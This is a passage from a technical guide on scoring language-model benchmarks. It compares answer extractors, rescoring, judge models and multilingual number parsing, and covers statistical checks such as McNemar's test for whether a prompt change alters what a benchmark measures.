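The software may also be a cause. Both studies used vLLM, but Lee and colleagues used the masking component llguidance, while Verma mentions another, XGrammar, as an example. Ray found that one small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, had different accuracy on two engines with the same answer-only schema.

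Ray also found a large loss that invalid output cannot explain. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned meeting requests into JSON calendar entries. All of its responses were valid with or without constrained decoding, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when Ray enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A mask that blocked only invalid tokens should have changed very little. The decoder may have forbidden some valid ways of writing the entry, such as a different field order or spacing, or some other setting may have differed between the runs. Something similar could have happened to Llama in Verma's test, and reading its forced responses would show whether it skipped the reasoning, ran out of tokens or made more mistakes.

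## Changing the extractor instead of the prompt

An evaluator can also keep the prompt and rescore the existing responses with a different extractor. The responses don't change, so the intended answers and the lenient score stay the same. If the strict score changes, the harness must be marking a different number of correct answers wrong or a different number of wrong answers correct.

Rescoring needs no further calls to the tested model and works on old runs, and the evaluator can list every mark that changed. Rescoring can't help when a response contains no answer.

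### One set of responses, three scores

Verma generated Qwen3-8B's responses to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, with a limit of 512 tokens, and scored the same text with three rules:

| Rule | Number it takes | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | The last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Marker | The number after `####`, as in GSM8K's own solutions | 1,159 | 87.87% |
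| Phrases | A number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, or else the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The scores differ by almost 36 points, and none of that difference comes from the model. The marker rule missed answers when the model put its final value somewhere other than after the marker. The phrase rule scored lowest because its patterns also matched intermediate steps in the arithmetic. When no phrase matches, it falls back on the last number, so it finds an answer in any response that contains a number. An evaluator who chose a rule by its parse rate could easily have chosen this one.

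Nobody read the responses to establish the intended answers, so the experiment doesn't show which score is closest to the lenient score. The highest score could include some wrong answers marked correct. In its chapter on truncation, the book also gives a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% for the same model, questions, engine and token limit, about four points above the marker rule's score here. The prompt or the rule presumably differed, but the word "strict" isn't enough to tell which.

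### The options

These are the main alternatives, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and last-number rules | The response | A letter or number, or nothing | Taking a value from the working |
| Symbolic matching | An extracted expression and the key | Equal or not equal | Rejecting a correct answer with extra markup |
| Small trained judge | Question, response and key | Probability that the answer is correct | Misjudging long solutions |
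| Large model as judge | Question, response and key | Correct or incorrect | Misjudging wordy or ambiguous answers |

Some trained models are extractors rather than judges. They take the question, the options and the response as input, but not the answer key, and return the option selected in the response. A separate program then compares that option with the key.

### Patterns and last-number rules

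Adding patterns costs almost nothing. Molfese and colleagues measured how well their 18 patterns worked by having four people read 1,000 responses and record the option each one chose, or that it gave no valid answer. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The table multiplies kappa by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement. It includes xFinder, the trained extractor, in its two sizes:

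| Extractor | Free prompt | Answer line only | Reasoning, then answer line | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 patterns | 90.7 | 97.9 | 84.3 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5B parameters | 94.8 | 98.4 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8B parameters | 95.8 | 98.4 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| People, with one another | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

All three extractors did worst on responses with written reasoning, the kind that zero-shot chain-of-thought produces. People had little trouble with these responses. The 8B xFinder did no better on them than the 0.5B version.

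A last-number rule finds more answers than most patterns, but it can also cause wrong responses to be marked correct. If the key is 4 and a response ends "The magnification is 5, not 4", the rule extracts 4 and the harness marks it right. Correct responses can also be marked wrong, as when OpenCompass ignored a correct boxed answer. Neither error lowers the parse rate. The last number in a solution often comes from a correct step towards the answer, so wrong responses are probably marked correct more often than blind guessing would suggest.

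Rules for extracting numbers also depend on the language. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten other languages. They began with extraction code from Kaggle, which searches for a keyword such as "Answer" in the right language, deletes all commas in the text after it, takes the last number and drops any zeros after a decimal point.

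That works for English, where two thousand is written "2,000". French and German can use a dot to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so the code reads "2.000" as 2 and a price of "12,50" as 1250. Both responses count as parsed because the code found a number.

Peter and colleagues replaced this code with a rule that takes the last number in the response and allows for other number formats. On the original French questions, GPT-5's score rose from 80.0% to 90.0%. DeepSeek V3 stayed at 91.2%, so its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 11.2 points to 1.2. Correcting the test questions, several of which had translation errors, raised GPT-5's French score by another 8.4 points.

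The same error could have affected German, but the new rule changed no model's score on the original German questions, perhaps because the models wrote their answers without separators. The largest change was in Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B often used Bengali numerals. Converting them to the digits used in the answer key raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%. Someone comparing languages with the old code would have greatly underestimated the model's ability to do mathematics in Bengali.

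The new rule assumes that two zeros after a comma or dot are the cents in a price, and drops them. This is reasonable for MGSM because every answer should be a whole number, but Peter and colleagues warn that the rule needs revising before anyone uses it on other tasks. No rule can interpret "2.000" correctly in every language unless it takes the language as an input.

Some evaluators avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. This tests something different because the model writes no reasoning first. It can also give very misleading scores. On one set of 1,000 MMLU questions, Verma measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy as 77.2% from its written answers but 21.1% from the letter probabilities at the start of its chat reply, where the model was not necessarily about to write a letter.

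### Symbolic matching

A symbolic matcher parses the extracted answer and the answer key and checks whether they are mathematically equal, as 0.5 and 1/2 are. It corrects matching errors but not parse failures.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues already used such a program, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, for all the mathematics scores in their comparison of 36 models. Patterns combined with Math-Verify agreed with the large model they used as a reference on 94.4% of GSM8K responses but only 73.3% of MATH responses.

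Most of the scoring errors on MATH occurred after extraction, when answers were matched to the reference. Matching errors cost Qwen-3 32B 25.8 points, Gemma-3 27B 27.0 points and Phi-4 14B 26.8 points, while on GSM8K none of them lost more than 1.3 points. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, but MATH answers can be fractions, intervals or formulas. The losses on MATH are so similar across model families that a shared cause seems likely, such as the way the harness passed expressions to Math-Verify, which rejected the boxed 45 because of its markup.

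These results therefore provide little evidence about how well symbolic matching works on clean input, but they show that adding a matcher does not guarantee a sound score.

### A small trained judge

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then trained a judge to replace both the patterns and the matcher. They started with EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, and trained it on about a million examples. Each example contained a question, a model's response, the key and the large model's verdict. The judge returns the probability that the response is correct, and they counted a probability above 0.5 as a pass.

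The table shows how often several methods agreed with the large model's verdicts, in percent:

| Method | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD-v2 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a matching program | 88.7 | 68.0 | 72.3 | 94.4 | 73.3 |
| Trained EuroBERT judge, 0.2B | 96.4 | 93.5 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 93.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, as released | 56.9 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 71.2 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, trained as a judge | 87.5 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 97.2 | 90.5 |
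| Qwen-3 14B, as released | 97.0 | 95.3 | 81.1 | 99.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B, as released | 96.1 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 98.6 | 94.1 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 68.7 | 73.5 | 53.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 |

The small judge roughly matched general-purpose models 60 to 70 times its size and beat them on SQuAD-v2, where answers come from a passage. It judges a response in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and a version trained for two hours was nearly as good on multiple choice and mathematics.

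These figures measure agreement with another model, so they need adjusting to estimate agreement with people. Let $A_S$ be a method's agreement with the large model and $\rho$ the large model's agreement with people. Every verdict is either right or wrong, so two disagreements cancel out:

$$A_H = \rho A_S + (1-\rho)(1-A_S)$$

For multiple choice, the small judge agreed with the large model 97.7% of the time on average. With $\rho$ at 0.975 from the human check, the small judge's estimated agreement with people is 95.3%, compared with 91.7% for mathematics and 87.2% for answers taken from a passage. The formula assumes that the small judge agrees with the large model equally often whether the large model is right or wrong. This is doubtful because the small judge learned from the large model's verdicts and may have learned its mistakes. But even if it had copied every mistake, its agreement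 with people on multiple choice would still be 95.2%.

The judge did worst on long mathematics solutions. On Ministral-3 3B's responses to the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, it agreed with the large model on 17, while patterns and Math-Verify agreed with the large model on 24. The judge's training data included GSM8K and MATH but no AIME questions.

Using the judge only when the patterns find nothing requires fewer judge calls. On multiple choice, this raised agreement from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the judge read every response. On mathematics, it raised agreement from 87.3% to 89.9%, compared with 93.9% for the judge alone. A fallback can't correct an answer that the patterns found but the harness marked wrongly, and such errors were more common than parse failures.

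A judge can also make the format instruction unnecessary. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran the same models without that instruction, and a judge trained on the resulting responses agreed with the large model about as often as before on multiple choice and mathematics. Requesting a final answer line did not visibly lower the models' average accuracy on these tests. Accuracy on GSM8K was 73.6% with and without the request, while on MMLU-Pro it was 44.3% with the request and 42.6% without, and on MATH it was 60.2% with and 57.3% without.

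The pattern was different for answers taken from a passage. On HotpotQA, average accuracy was 71.0% with the request and 82.4% without it. The request required models to copy the exact words from the passage, which is harder than answering freely. The large model may also have been more likely to mark longer answers correct.

### Large models as judges

The simplest judge is an existing model that is given the question, the response and the answer key, and asked whether the response is correct. Accuracy rose with model size but levelled off at around 10 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 0.6B was close to useless without extra training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict did not help. JudgeLM did badly despite its size and its training as a judge, perhaps because it rates responses from 1 to 10 instead of deciding whether they match the key.

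*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European open model, includes a direct comparison with human marking. Gisserot-Boukhlef is among the contributors, so the report is not fully independent of the results above. Three models answered 100 questions from each of four tests, using a prompt that asked for the words "the answer is X". A person checked every response against the key. The report gives the average verdict of three large judge models, the largest with 235 billion parameters.

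Each cell gives the score in percent from patterns, then from the judges, then from the human reader:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 88.7 / 89 | 79 / 84 / 85 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66.3 / 66 | 59 / 73.7 / 73 | 59 / 61 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92.3 / 92 | 59 / 90 / 90 | 82 / 93 / 93 |
| GPQA | 42 / 49.3 / 50 | 54 / 64 / 62 | 46 / 46.3 / 46 |

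On MMLU, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen when the patterns extracted the answers, but five points lower when a human reader did. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes the reversal to Gemma's closer adherence to the requested format. A five-point lead on 100 questions is weak evidence that one model is better in general, but the scoring error is real because both methods scored the same responses.

Other rows show larger distortions. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma and Qwen tied when scored with the patterns, but the human reader found a 14-point gap. On GSM8K, Gemma scored 25 points higher than Llama with the patterns, but the human reader found a gap of only one point.

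The judges' scores were always within two points of the human score. The two largest errors were both overestimates, including one for Gemma on MMLU-Pro, where the patterns matched the human score exactly. A two-point error is small compared with the losses from these patterns, but it can still reorder models with similar scores.

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, by Tam and colleagues, also reports a large gap between scores from a regular expression and overall scores, for which a second language model read the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's free-text answers on GSM8K scored 43.7% with the regular expression and 75.5% overall. The choice of extractor affected the paper's main argument. The same model scored 49.3% when the prompt requested JSON with a schema, so with the regular expression alone, free text would have looked slightly worse than JSON instead of far better.

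Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues looked at the 80 cases where a human reader disagreed with their large judge. A third were ambiguous answers that a marker could reasonably accept or reject. Another 22% were wordy responses in which several valid steps or partial answers misled the judge. The judge simply misread the answer in 17% of cases, and the human reader misread it in 19%.

### When the extractor supplies the answer

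A language model used to extract answers may also have learned the subject being tested, so it can fill in an answer that the tested model never gave. Molfese and colleagues found that when xFinder disagreed with people, it most often picked an option where they saw no valid answer, even though its training data included responses without one.

They tested this on 2,000 altered or purpose-written responses, which they checked by hand. In half of them, the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion gave another. The 8B xFinder flagged 1.9% of these as having no valid answer, and the 0.5B version flagged 0.6%. The other half argued for several options, and the 8B version flagged 10.9% of these, while the 0.5B version flagged 0.9%.

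The results for the first half are debatable. In one real response, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues count this as having no valid answer, but an evaluator could just as reasonably take the stated conclusion as final and mark it wrong. xFinder's failure to flag such responses is an error only under the stricter definition. Responses that endorse every option in turn more clearly lack a valid answer, and xFinder failed to flag most of those too.

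A further test used three kinds of ambiguous response, written to get xFinder to answer the question itself. The right output was always "no valid answer". On MMLU-Redux, the 8B version chose an option for 15.3% to 58.9% of the responses, depending on the wording. When it did, it chose the question's correct answer 68.2% to 74.8% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was evidently solving many of the questions.

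The 0.5B version chose an option even more often with one wording (96.9%) but was correct only 23.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing. Guessing still adds undeserved marks to the score, though fewer.

With the wording that produced the 58.9% rate, the 8B version would have earned marks for about 40% of responses that contained no answer. Ordinary responses are less likely to cause this error, so that figure is probably too high for a normal evaluation, but the effect could still matter. At least 21 of the 250 human-read responses to the reasoning prompt had no valid answer. Credit for 40% of those would add 3.4 points to the score, which is more than the actual 2.7-point gap between xFinder's score and the patterns' score for that prompt.

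That gap could therefore come from correct answers that the patterns missed, answers that xFinder supplied, or both. Reading the responses where only xFinder found an answer would show which.

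## Testing whether a prompt fix changed what is measured

Unlike rescoring old responses, changing the prompt produces new ones. Even if more of them parse and the strict score rises, the test may no longer measure the same ability. To check this, an evaluator needs a clear idea of what the test was meant to measure.

Test designers call what is measured the construct. The usual definition comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish jointly. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, quote it from the 2014 edition as the "concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure".

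*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence for claims about its construct. The paper gives GSM8K's construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, which doesn't include formatting answers with colons, boxes or braces.

### Accommodation and modification

Schools and exam boards have long had to decide which changes to a test are fair. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates target skills, which a test is meant to measure, from access skills, which a person needs to take the test. On an exam about the theory of testing, calculating a standard error is a target skill, while filling in the circles on a machine-read answer sheet without going outside them is an access skill. A student who fills them in badly can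 lose marks for answers that a person could read, much like a model that writes "so option H is correct" when the extractor matches only "Answer: H".

As Lovett explains, the 2014 *Standards* distinguish two kinds of change to a test. An accommodation keeps scores comparable with those from the original test, and a modification does not. According to NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, this is because a modification makes the test more accessible for some people but also affects the construct, so the scores mean something different. After an accommodation, the scores should be similar enough to combine with those from the original test.

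The same change can be an accommodation on one test and a modification on another. In one of Lovett's examples, a school has someone read a history exam aloud to a student with a visual impairment, who still has to know the history. But *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests* warns that reading aloud may dramatically change what a reading test measures. The construct therefore has to be defined first, and the Center for Assessment's *A Framework to Support States* suggests that test providers describe it and explain why their accommodations do not alter it.

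An evaluator can do the same for a prompt. On a reasoning benchmark, the instruction to finish with "Answer: X" is meant as an accommodation, because writing that line is an access skill. It becomes a modification if it leads the model to skip its reasoning. A JSON field that makes a model reason where it used to guess is also a modification, even though it raises the score. The new version may be a better test of reasoning, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

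Answer formats have caused similar problems in tests for people. Rodriguez and Thurlow point out that drag-and-drop questions require good vision and fine motor control whatever the subject. They also cite research that found construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure, in a test where people had to create mathematical expressions. Similarly, a model may solve a problem correctly but write its answer in LaTeX that the scorer rejects.

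The comparison is limited because schools usually give an accommodation to particular students who need it, while evaluators often give a new prompt to every model. The label alone also doesn't show whether a change has kept scores comparable. Lovett notes that this is often unclear in practice and calls it "always an empirical question".

### Should format-following count?

Some evaluators want to keep format-following out of scores for other abilities. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues call it an important capability but argue that it should not confound measures of knowledge, mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 21.1% used structured answer formats such as JSON for at least some questions. They recommend testing format skills separately, allowing retries, and validating any model that extracts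 the answers. A retry should ask only for the answer line, because a whole new response would also give the model a second chance at the question.

Format skills are also hard to test separately. *EuroLLM-22B* uses judge models to mark knowledge and reasoning, and measures instruction-following with a separate benchmark, IFEval, which has instructions such as avoiding a certain word or dividing the response into a given number of sections. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had similar IFEval scores, 82.8 and 80.7. But in the same report's check of 100 GSM8K questions, pattern matching scored Llama 35 points lower than a human reader did, and Gemma 11 points lower. The IFEval scores did not predict how many marks each model would lose. An independent test of format skill needs to use the answer format of the benchmark being run, preferably after a long piece of reasoning.

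The opposing view is that a model that often breaks the format is less capable in practice, because a program that takes a dosage or a delivery date from its response can't handle unusual phrasing. Lovett raises a related concern about human tests, that performance with an accommodation may not carry over to settings where it isn't available. Similarly, a lenient score could overstate how well a model would do inside software.

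This is a good argument for measuring format-following, but a weaker one for relying on a benchmark's strict score. That score shows whether one harness could parse the answers, and a company's software will probably use a different prompt and parser. The company's developers can also enforce a schema or add a second call to reformat the answer. A strict score measures usable ability well only when the test reproduces the conditions in which the model will be used.

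Which position is right depends on why someone is running the test. NCME defines validity in terms of a particular interpretation of the scores for a given use, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list purposes that include measuring capabilities, tracking progress, comparing systems and estimating risks. They also mention companies that want to know whether a system can automate a specific task. Here is how some common purposes line up with the two scores:

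| Purpose | Main score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing knowledge or reasoning | Lenient | Format is an access skill |
| Tracking progress in reasoning over time | Lenient | Better formatting could look like better reasoning |
| Estimating dangerous capabilities | Lenient | A person misusing the model can read an untidy answer |
| Choosing a model for automated work | Strict, with the real prompt and parser | Software has to read the answer |
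| Testing instruction-following | Strict, or the format-following rate | Format is part of the construct |

Most benchmarks that use zero-shot chain-of-thought are meant to measure knowledge or reasoning, so the case for separation is stronger for them. For the last purpose in the table, a clearer format instruction may be a modification, since it makes the tested skill easier to perform.

### Scoring both prompts both ways

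Testing a prompt fix means running the old and new prompts on the same questions and scoring both sets of responses strictly and leniently. Everything else should stay fixed, including the model version, sampling settings and token limit. If the new prompt asks for a different answer line, one extractor should handle both forms, because changing the extractor could also change the strict score. Preferably, the person or model doing the lenient scoring should not be told which prompt produced each response.

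Let $S$ be the strict score and $L$ the lenient score. Let $D = L - S$ be the share of questions where the model gave a right answer but the harness gave no mark, less any undeserved marks. Then

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = (L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}}) + (D_{\text{old}} - D_{\text{new}})$$

In words, the change in the strict score equals the change in the lenient score plus the reduction in correct answers lost to parsing. This is true by definition, regardless of why answers went unparsed. If the harness also makes matching errors, the last term includes them.

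Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 63.0% | 65.0% | +2.0 |
| Lenient score | 67.0% | 65.3% | −1.7 |
| Right answers lost to parsing | 4.0% | 0.3% | −3.7 |

The strict score rises by 2 points even though the model gives fewer right answers. The harness missed 40 right answers before the fix and misses 3 after it, which adds 3.7 points. The model also gives 17 fewer right answers, which takes away 1.7 points. An evaluator who saw only the strict score would call the fix a success and miss the loss in accuracy.

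If the harness had initially missed only 20 right answers, the same fall in accuracy would have exactly cancelled the gain, and the strict score would not have changed. Molfese and colleagues tested a constrained prompt that had nearly this result.

If a fix only makes answers easier to parse, the lenient score should stay about the same, and the whole gain should come from recovered answers. A rise in the lenient score is as much a warning as a fall, because it suggests that the new prompt changed how the model solves the problems or led it to guess where it previously gave no answer.

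### Is the fall in the lenient score real?

A drop of 1.7 points on 1,000 questions could be chance. The right comparison uses the fact that the model answered the same questions twice. These are the lenient marks for the example:

| | Right with new prompt | Wrong with new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with old prompt | 610 | 60 | 670 |
| Wrong with old prompt | 43 | 287 | 330 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

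The 897 questions with the same mark both times reveal nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 103. If the prompts were equally good, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and about half of the 103 would have turned wrong. With $b$ answers turning wrong and $c$ turning right, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-43)^2}{60+43} = \frac{289}{103} \approx 2.81$$

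This gives a p-value of about 0.09. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 43 would occur about 9% of the time. Some versions of the test apply a continuity correction, subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more conservative. Here the corrected statistic is 2.49, with a p-value of about 0.11.

By the usual threshold of 0.05, neither result is significant. It would be a mistake to conclude that the new prompt is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the lenient score is approximately

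$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. This works out as −1.7 points, give or take 2.0, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 0.3. Nor does a p-value of 0.09 mean that there is a 91% chance the prompt did harm. It describes how often chance would produce such a split, and says nothing directly about how likely chance is to be the explanation.

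Anyone who wants to show that a fix is an accommodation needs evidence that any change in accuracy is small; failing to detect a change isn't enough. They can decide in advance how large a change would be acceptable, say one point either way, and accept the fix only if the whole interval for the change lies inside that range. With answers changing at the rate in the example, this would take about 4,000 questions even if the estimated change were exactly zero. Many benchmarks are too small for that, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is far too small. On these benchmarks, evaluators often won't be able to tell whether the fix changed accuracy by a point or two.

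Pairing still roughly halves the margin, which would have been about 4.1 points instead of 2.0 if the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a clear result. It used McNemar's test to compare models with thinking mode on and off, on tasks such as recognising palindromes. With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% of 800 palindrome questions right with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. The reported odds ratio of 27.5 implies that turning thinking on made 55 right answers wrong and only 2 wrong answers right. Fewer answers changed than in the invented example, but nearly all changed in the same direction, and the result stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests.

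Larni and colleagues counted unparsed answers as wrong and also reported them separately. There were no parse errors in this comparison, so unparsed answers could not explain the drop.

Such tests are still unusual. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

McNemar's test can also miss changes that cancel out. If 60 answers turned wrong and 60 turned right, the statistic would be zero even though the prompt might have affected 120 questions. The test also treats the questions as independent, which makes the p-value too small if many of them share a passage. Applied to the strict marks, it would test only whether the strict score rose, which provides little evidence about the construct.

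### Rerunning the old prompt

When a model samples its responses, some answers will change between runs of the same prompt. Running the old prompt a second time shows how many.

If the two runs of the old prompt disagree on 95 of the 1,000 questions, most of the 103 changes between the prompts probably have nothing to do with the new wording. If the two runs disagree on only 20, the new wording has affected many more answers than the net loss of 17 suggests.

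The rerun also indicates how to get a more precise result. If a model's answers vary a lot between runs, the evaluator can narrow the interval by running each prompt several times and averaging the marks for each question. Repeated runs add little when the answers hardly vary, so the evaluator then needs more questions.

Evaluators should run both prompts on the full set of questions, even if only a few answers went unparsed. If they try the new prompt only on the questions answered incorrectly with the old one, some answers will become correct by chance and none can become incorrect. Any prompt will then look like an improvement, including the old one run a second time.

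Bean and colleagues note that minor variations in a prompt can affect language models. A rerun doesn't measure this sensitivity, so a neutral rewording, such as changing "Solve this problem" to "Solve the following problem", is a useful extra comparison. If the rewording changes as many answers as the format instruction did, the format probably isn't the cause.

### Comparing response lengths

If a format instruction only affects the last line, the reasoning above it should be about as long as before. A large drop in length suggests that the model is writing out less of its reasoning, which is a reason to suspect that the instruction changed what the chain-of-thought test measures. Lee and colleagues found that structured responses were usually shorter than free-text ones.

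The average length can barely change even when more responses skip most of the reasoning. For example, a new prompt might reduce the median length only from 210 tokens to 200, but raise the share of responses with almost no reasoning from 1% to 6%. That is about 50 more responses that go almost straight to the answer. It is better to compare lengths question by question, leaving out the answer line so that extra formatting does not count as reasoning. The comparison should also include the share of truncated responses, because a new prompt that makes responses longer can push more of them over the token limit.

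A change in response length doesn't by itself show that the new prompt changed how the model solves problems. A response can be 50 tokens shorter only because the model dropped a closing summary. The length can also stay the same when the model starts stating its answer in the first sentence and using the rest to justify it. The evidence would be stronger if responses became much shorter on the 60 questions whose answers turned wrong but not on the 610 whose answers stayed right, though difficult questions may also produce more variable lengths.

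### Reading the changed answers

Carro and colleagues recommend looking at when and why models fail, as well as ranking them by a single number. The example has 103 changed answers, so one person could read every pair in about a day. For a larger test, a random sample of pairs from each direction of change would be enough.

For each pair, the reader should find where the two responses diverge. Sometimes the new response skips a step or makes a different reasoning mistake, which affects the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. In other cases the reasoning is the same but the model fills in the answer line wrongly, for instance by giving the letter of the wrong option. This is a formatting problem that the fix introduced, and lenient scoring may not catch it because the stated answer is wrong.

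Reading the responses also tests the lenient scorer. A model used as a judge can credit an answer that the response never gave, and it may do so more often with the old prompt, where more responses lack a clear answer. Suppose 12 of the 60 old responses that apparently turned from right to wrong contained no answer. They were never right, so the real split is 48 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Correcting these 12 errors among the 1,000 old responses reduces the loss in the lenient score from 1.7 points to 0.5, and McNemar's statistic from 2.81 to 0.27, with a p-value of about 0.60.

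The judge's errors could also hide harm done by the new prompt, since the judge might have marked both responses right when only the old one was. The sample should therefore include some questions whose mark did not change.

### Comparing the effect between models

Educational researchers have a similar check, which they call the interaction hypothesis. An accommodation should raise the scores of students who need it and have little or no effect on the rest. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes an experiment that tests students with and without disabilities, with and without the accommodation, to see whether only those with disabilities gain.

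If a prompt fix only makes answers easier to parse, it should raise the strict scores of models that had many correct answers that couldn't be parsed, barely change the strict scores of models that already follow the format, and leave every model's lenient score about the same. If a model with almost no parse failures gains several points, the prompt is changing more than whether answers can be parsed.

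The hypothesis has not held up very well in studies of people. A review commissioned by the National Research Council covered 38 empirical studies and found that all groups of students generally scored higher with accommodations. Extra time typically helped students without disabilities too, perhaps because the original time limit was an obstacle for everyone. Critics asked why this benefit should invalidate the scores of students who needed the help. They also doubted that a larger gain for the intended group was enough to show that the scores were valid.

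Evaluators of language models have some advantages over those researchers. They can test the same model on both versions without the first run affecting the second, provided each run starts afresh. They can also use lenient scoring to measure how much of a gain came from readability, instead of inferring it from the pattern of gains between groups. The interaction is still worth checking because it can reveal unequal harm. The National Research Council describes a study in which simpler English narrowed the gap between English learners and native speakers, but mainly because the native speakers did worse. A prompt fix could likewise bring two models' strict scores closer together by making the stronger model less accurate.

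Checking whether the prompt affects two models differently requires a test of the difference between their score changes. Suppose a second model has 38 answers turn wrong and 45 turn right on the same 1,000 questions, so its lenient score rises by 0.7 points while the first model's falls by 1.7. The difference between those changes is 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 if the two models' answers change independently. This suggests that the prompt affects the models differently, but the estimate is too uncertain to conclude that it does. Finding a significant change in one model but not the other wouldn't establish a difference either, since the two changes might be nearly the same size.

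Testing a fix on many models increases the chance of a false alarm. If the fix has no effect on any of 20 models, about one of them will still show a p-value below 0.05. Larni and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 models it falls to 0.0025. The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real harm to a single model easier to miss. A model with a large fall in its lenient score is therefore worth running again, even if the result misses the corrected threshold.

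## One prompt for every model or a tuned prompt for each

The same prompt change can help one model and harm another, so anyone comparing models has to decide whether to give them all the same prompt. A shared prompt may suit some models better than others. Tuning a prompt for each model avoids that problem, but the results then depend partly on the effort and skill that went into the tuning.

### How a shared prompt can favour one model

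Models learn different answer formats in training, so the same format instruction and parser can lower their scores by different amounts. This is why Gemma scored far higher than Llama on GSM8K in *EuroLLM-22B*, although both had the same prompt and a human reader found them almost equally accurate.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models with five prompts. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then the letter of the answer on the last line. They scored the same responses to 500 ARC-Challenge questions in three ways:

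| Model | Original scorer | Patterns | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The original scorer marked a response correct only if it or its last line began with the correct letter. Most responses had the letter inside a sentence, so every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The patterns looked for phrases such as "Answer: X". For the last column, Karmakar and Chatterjee added "Final answer:" to each response and made the model generate one letter.

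Qwen2.5 7B ranked last when patterns were used to extract answers and first when the models were forced to choose a letter. Some of its responses repeated themselves until they reached the 256-token limit, which caused extraction errors. All five models had the same prompt, limit and patterns, but using patterns instead of a forced letter lowered Qwen's score by about 19 points and the others' by one to three. Some of the forced letters may be guesses. Still, Qwen averaged 89.7% with the other four prompts, so its 71.0% with the patterns probably understates its ability.

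The order of a prompt's parts can also change how models rank. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, Gemma 3 4B had the highest accuracy of the five models (92.3%) when the instruction was next to the sentence. When the instruction came first and the request for an answer came after the sentence, Gemma scored 48.8% and ranked fourth. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 86.0%. On the two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by at most 6.3 points.

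### The case for tuning each prompt

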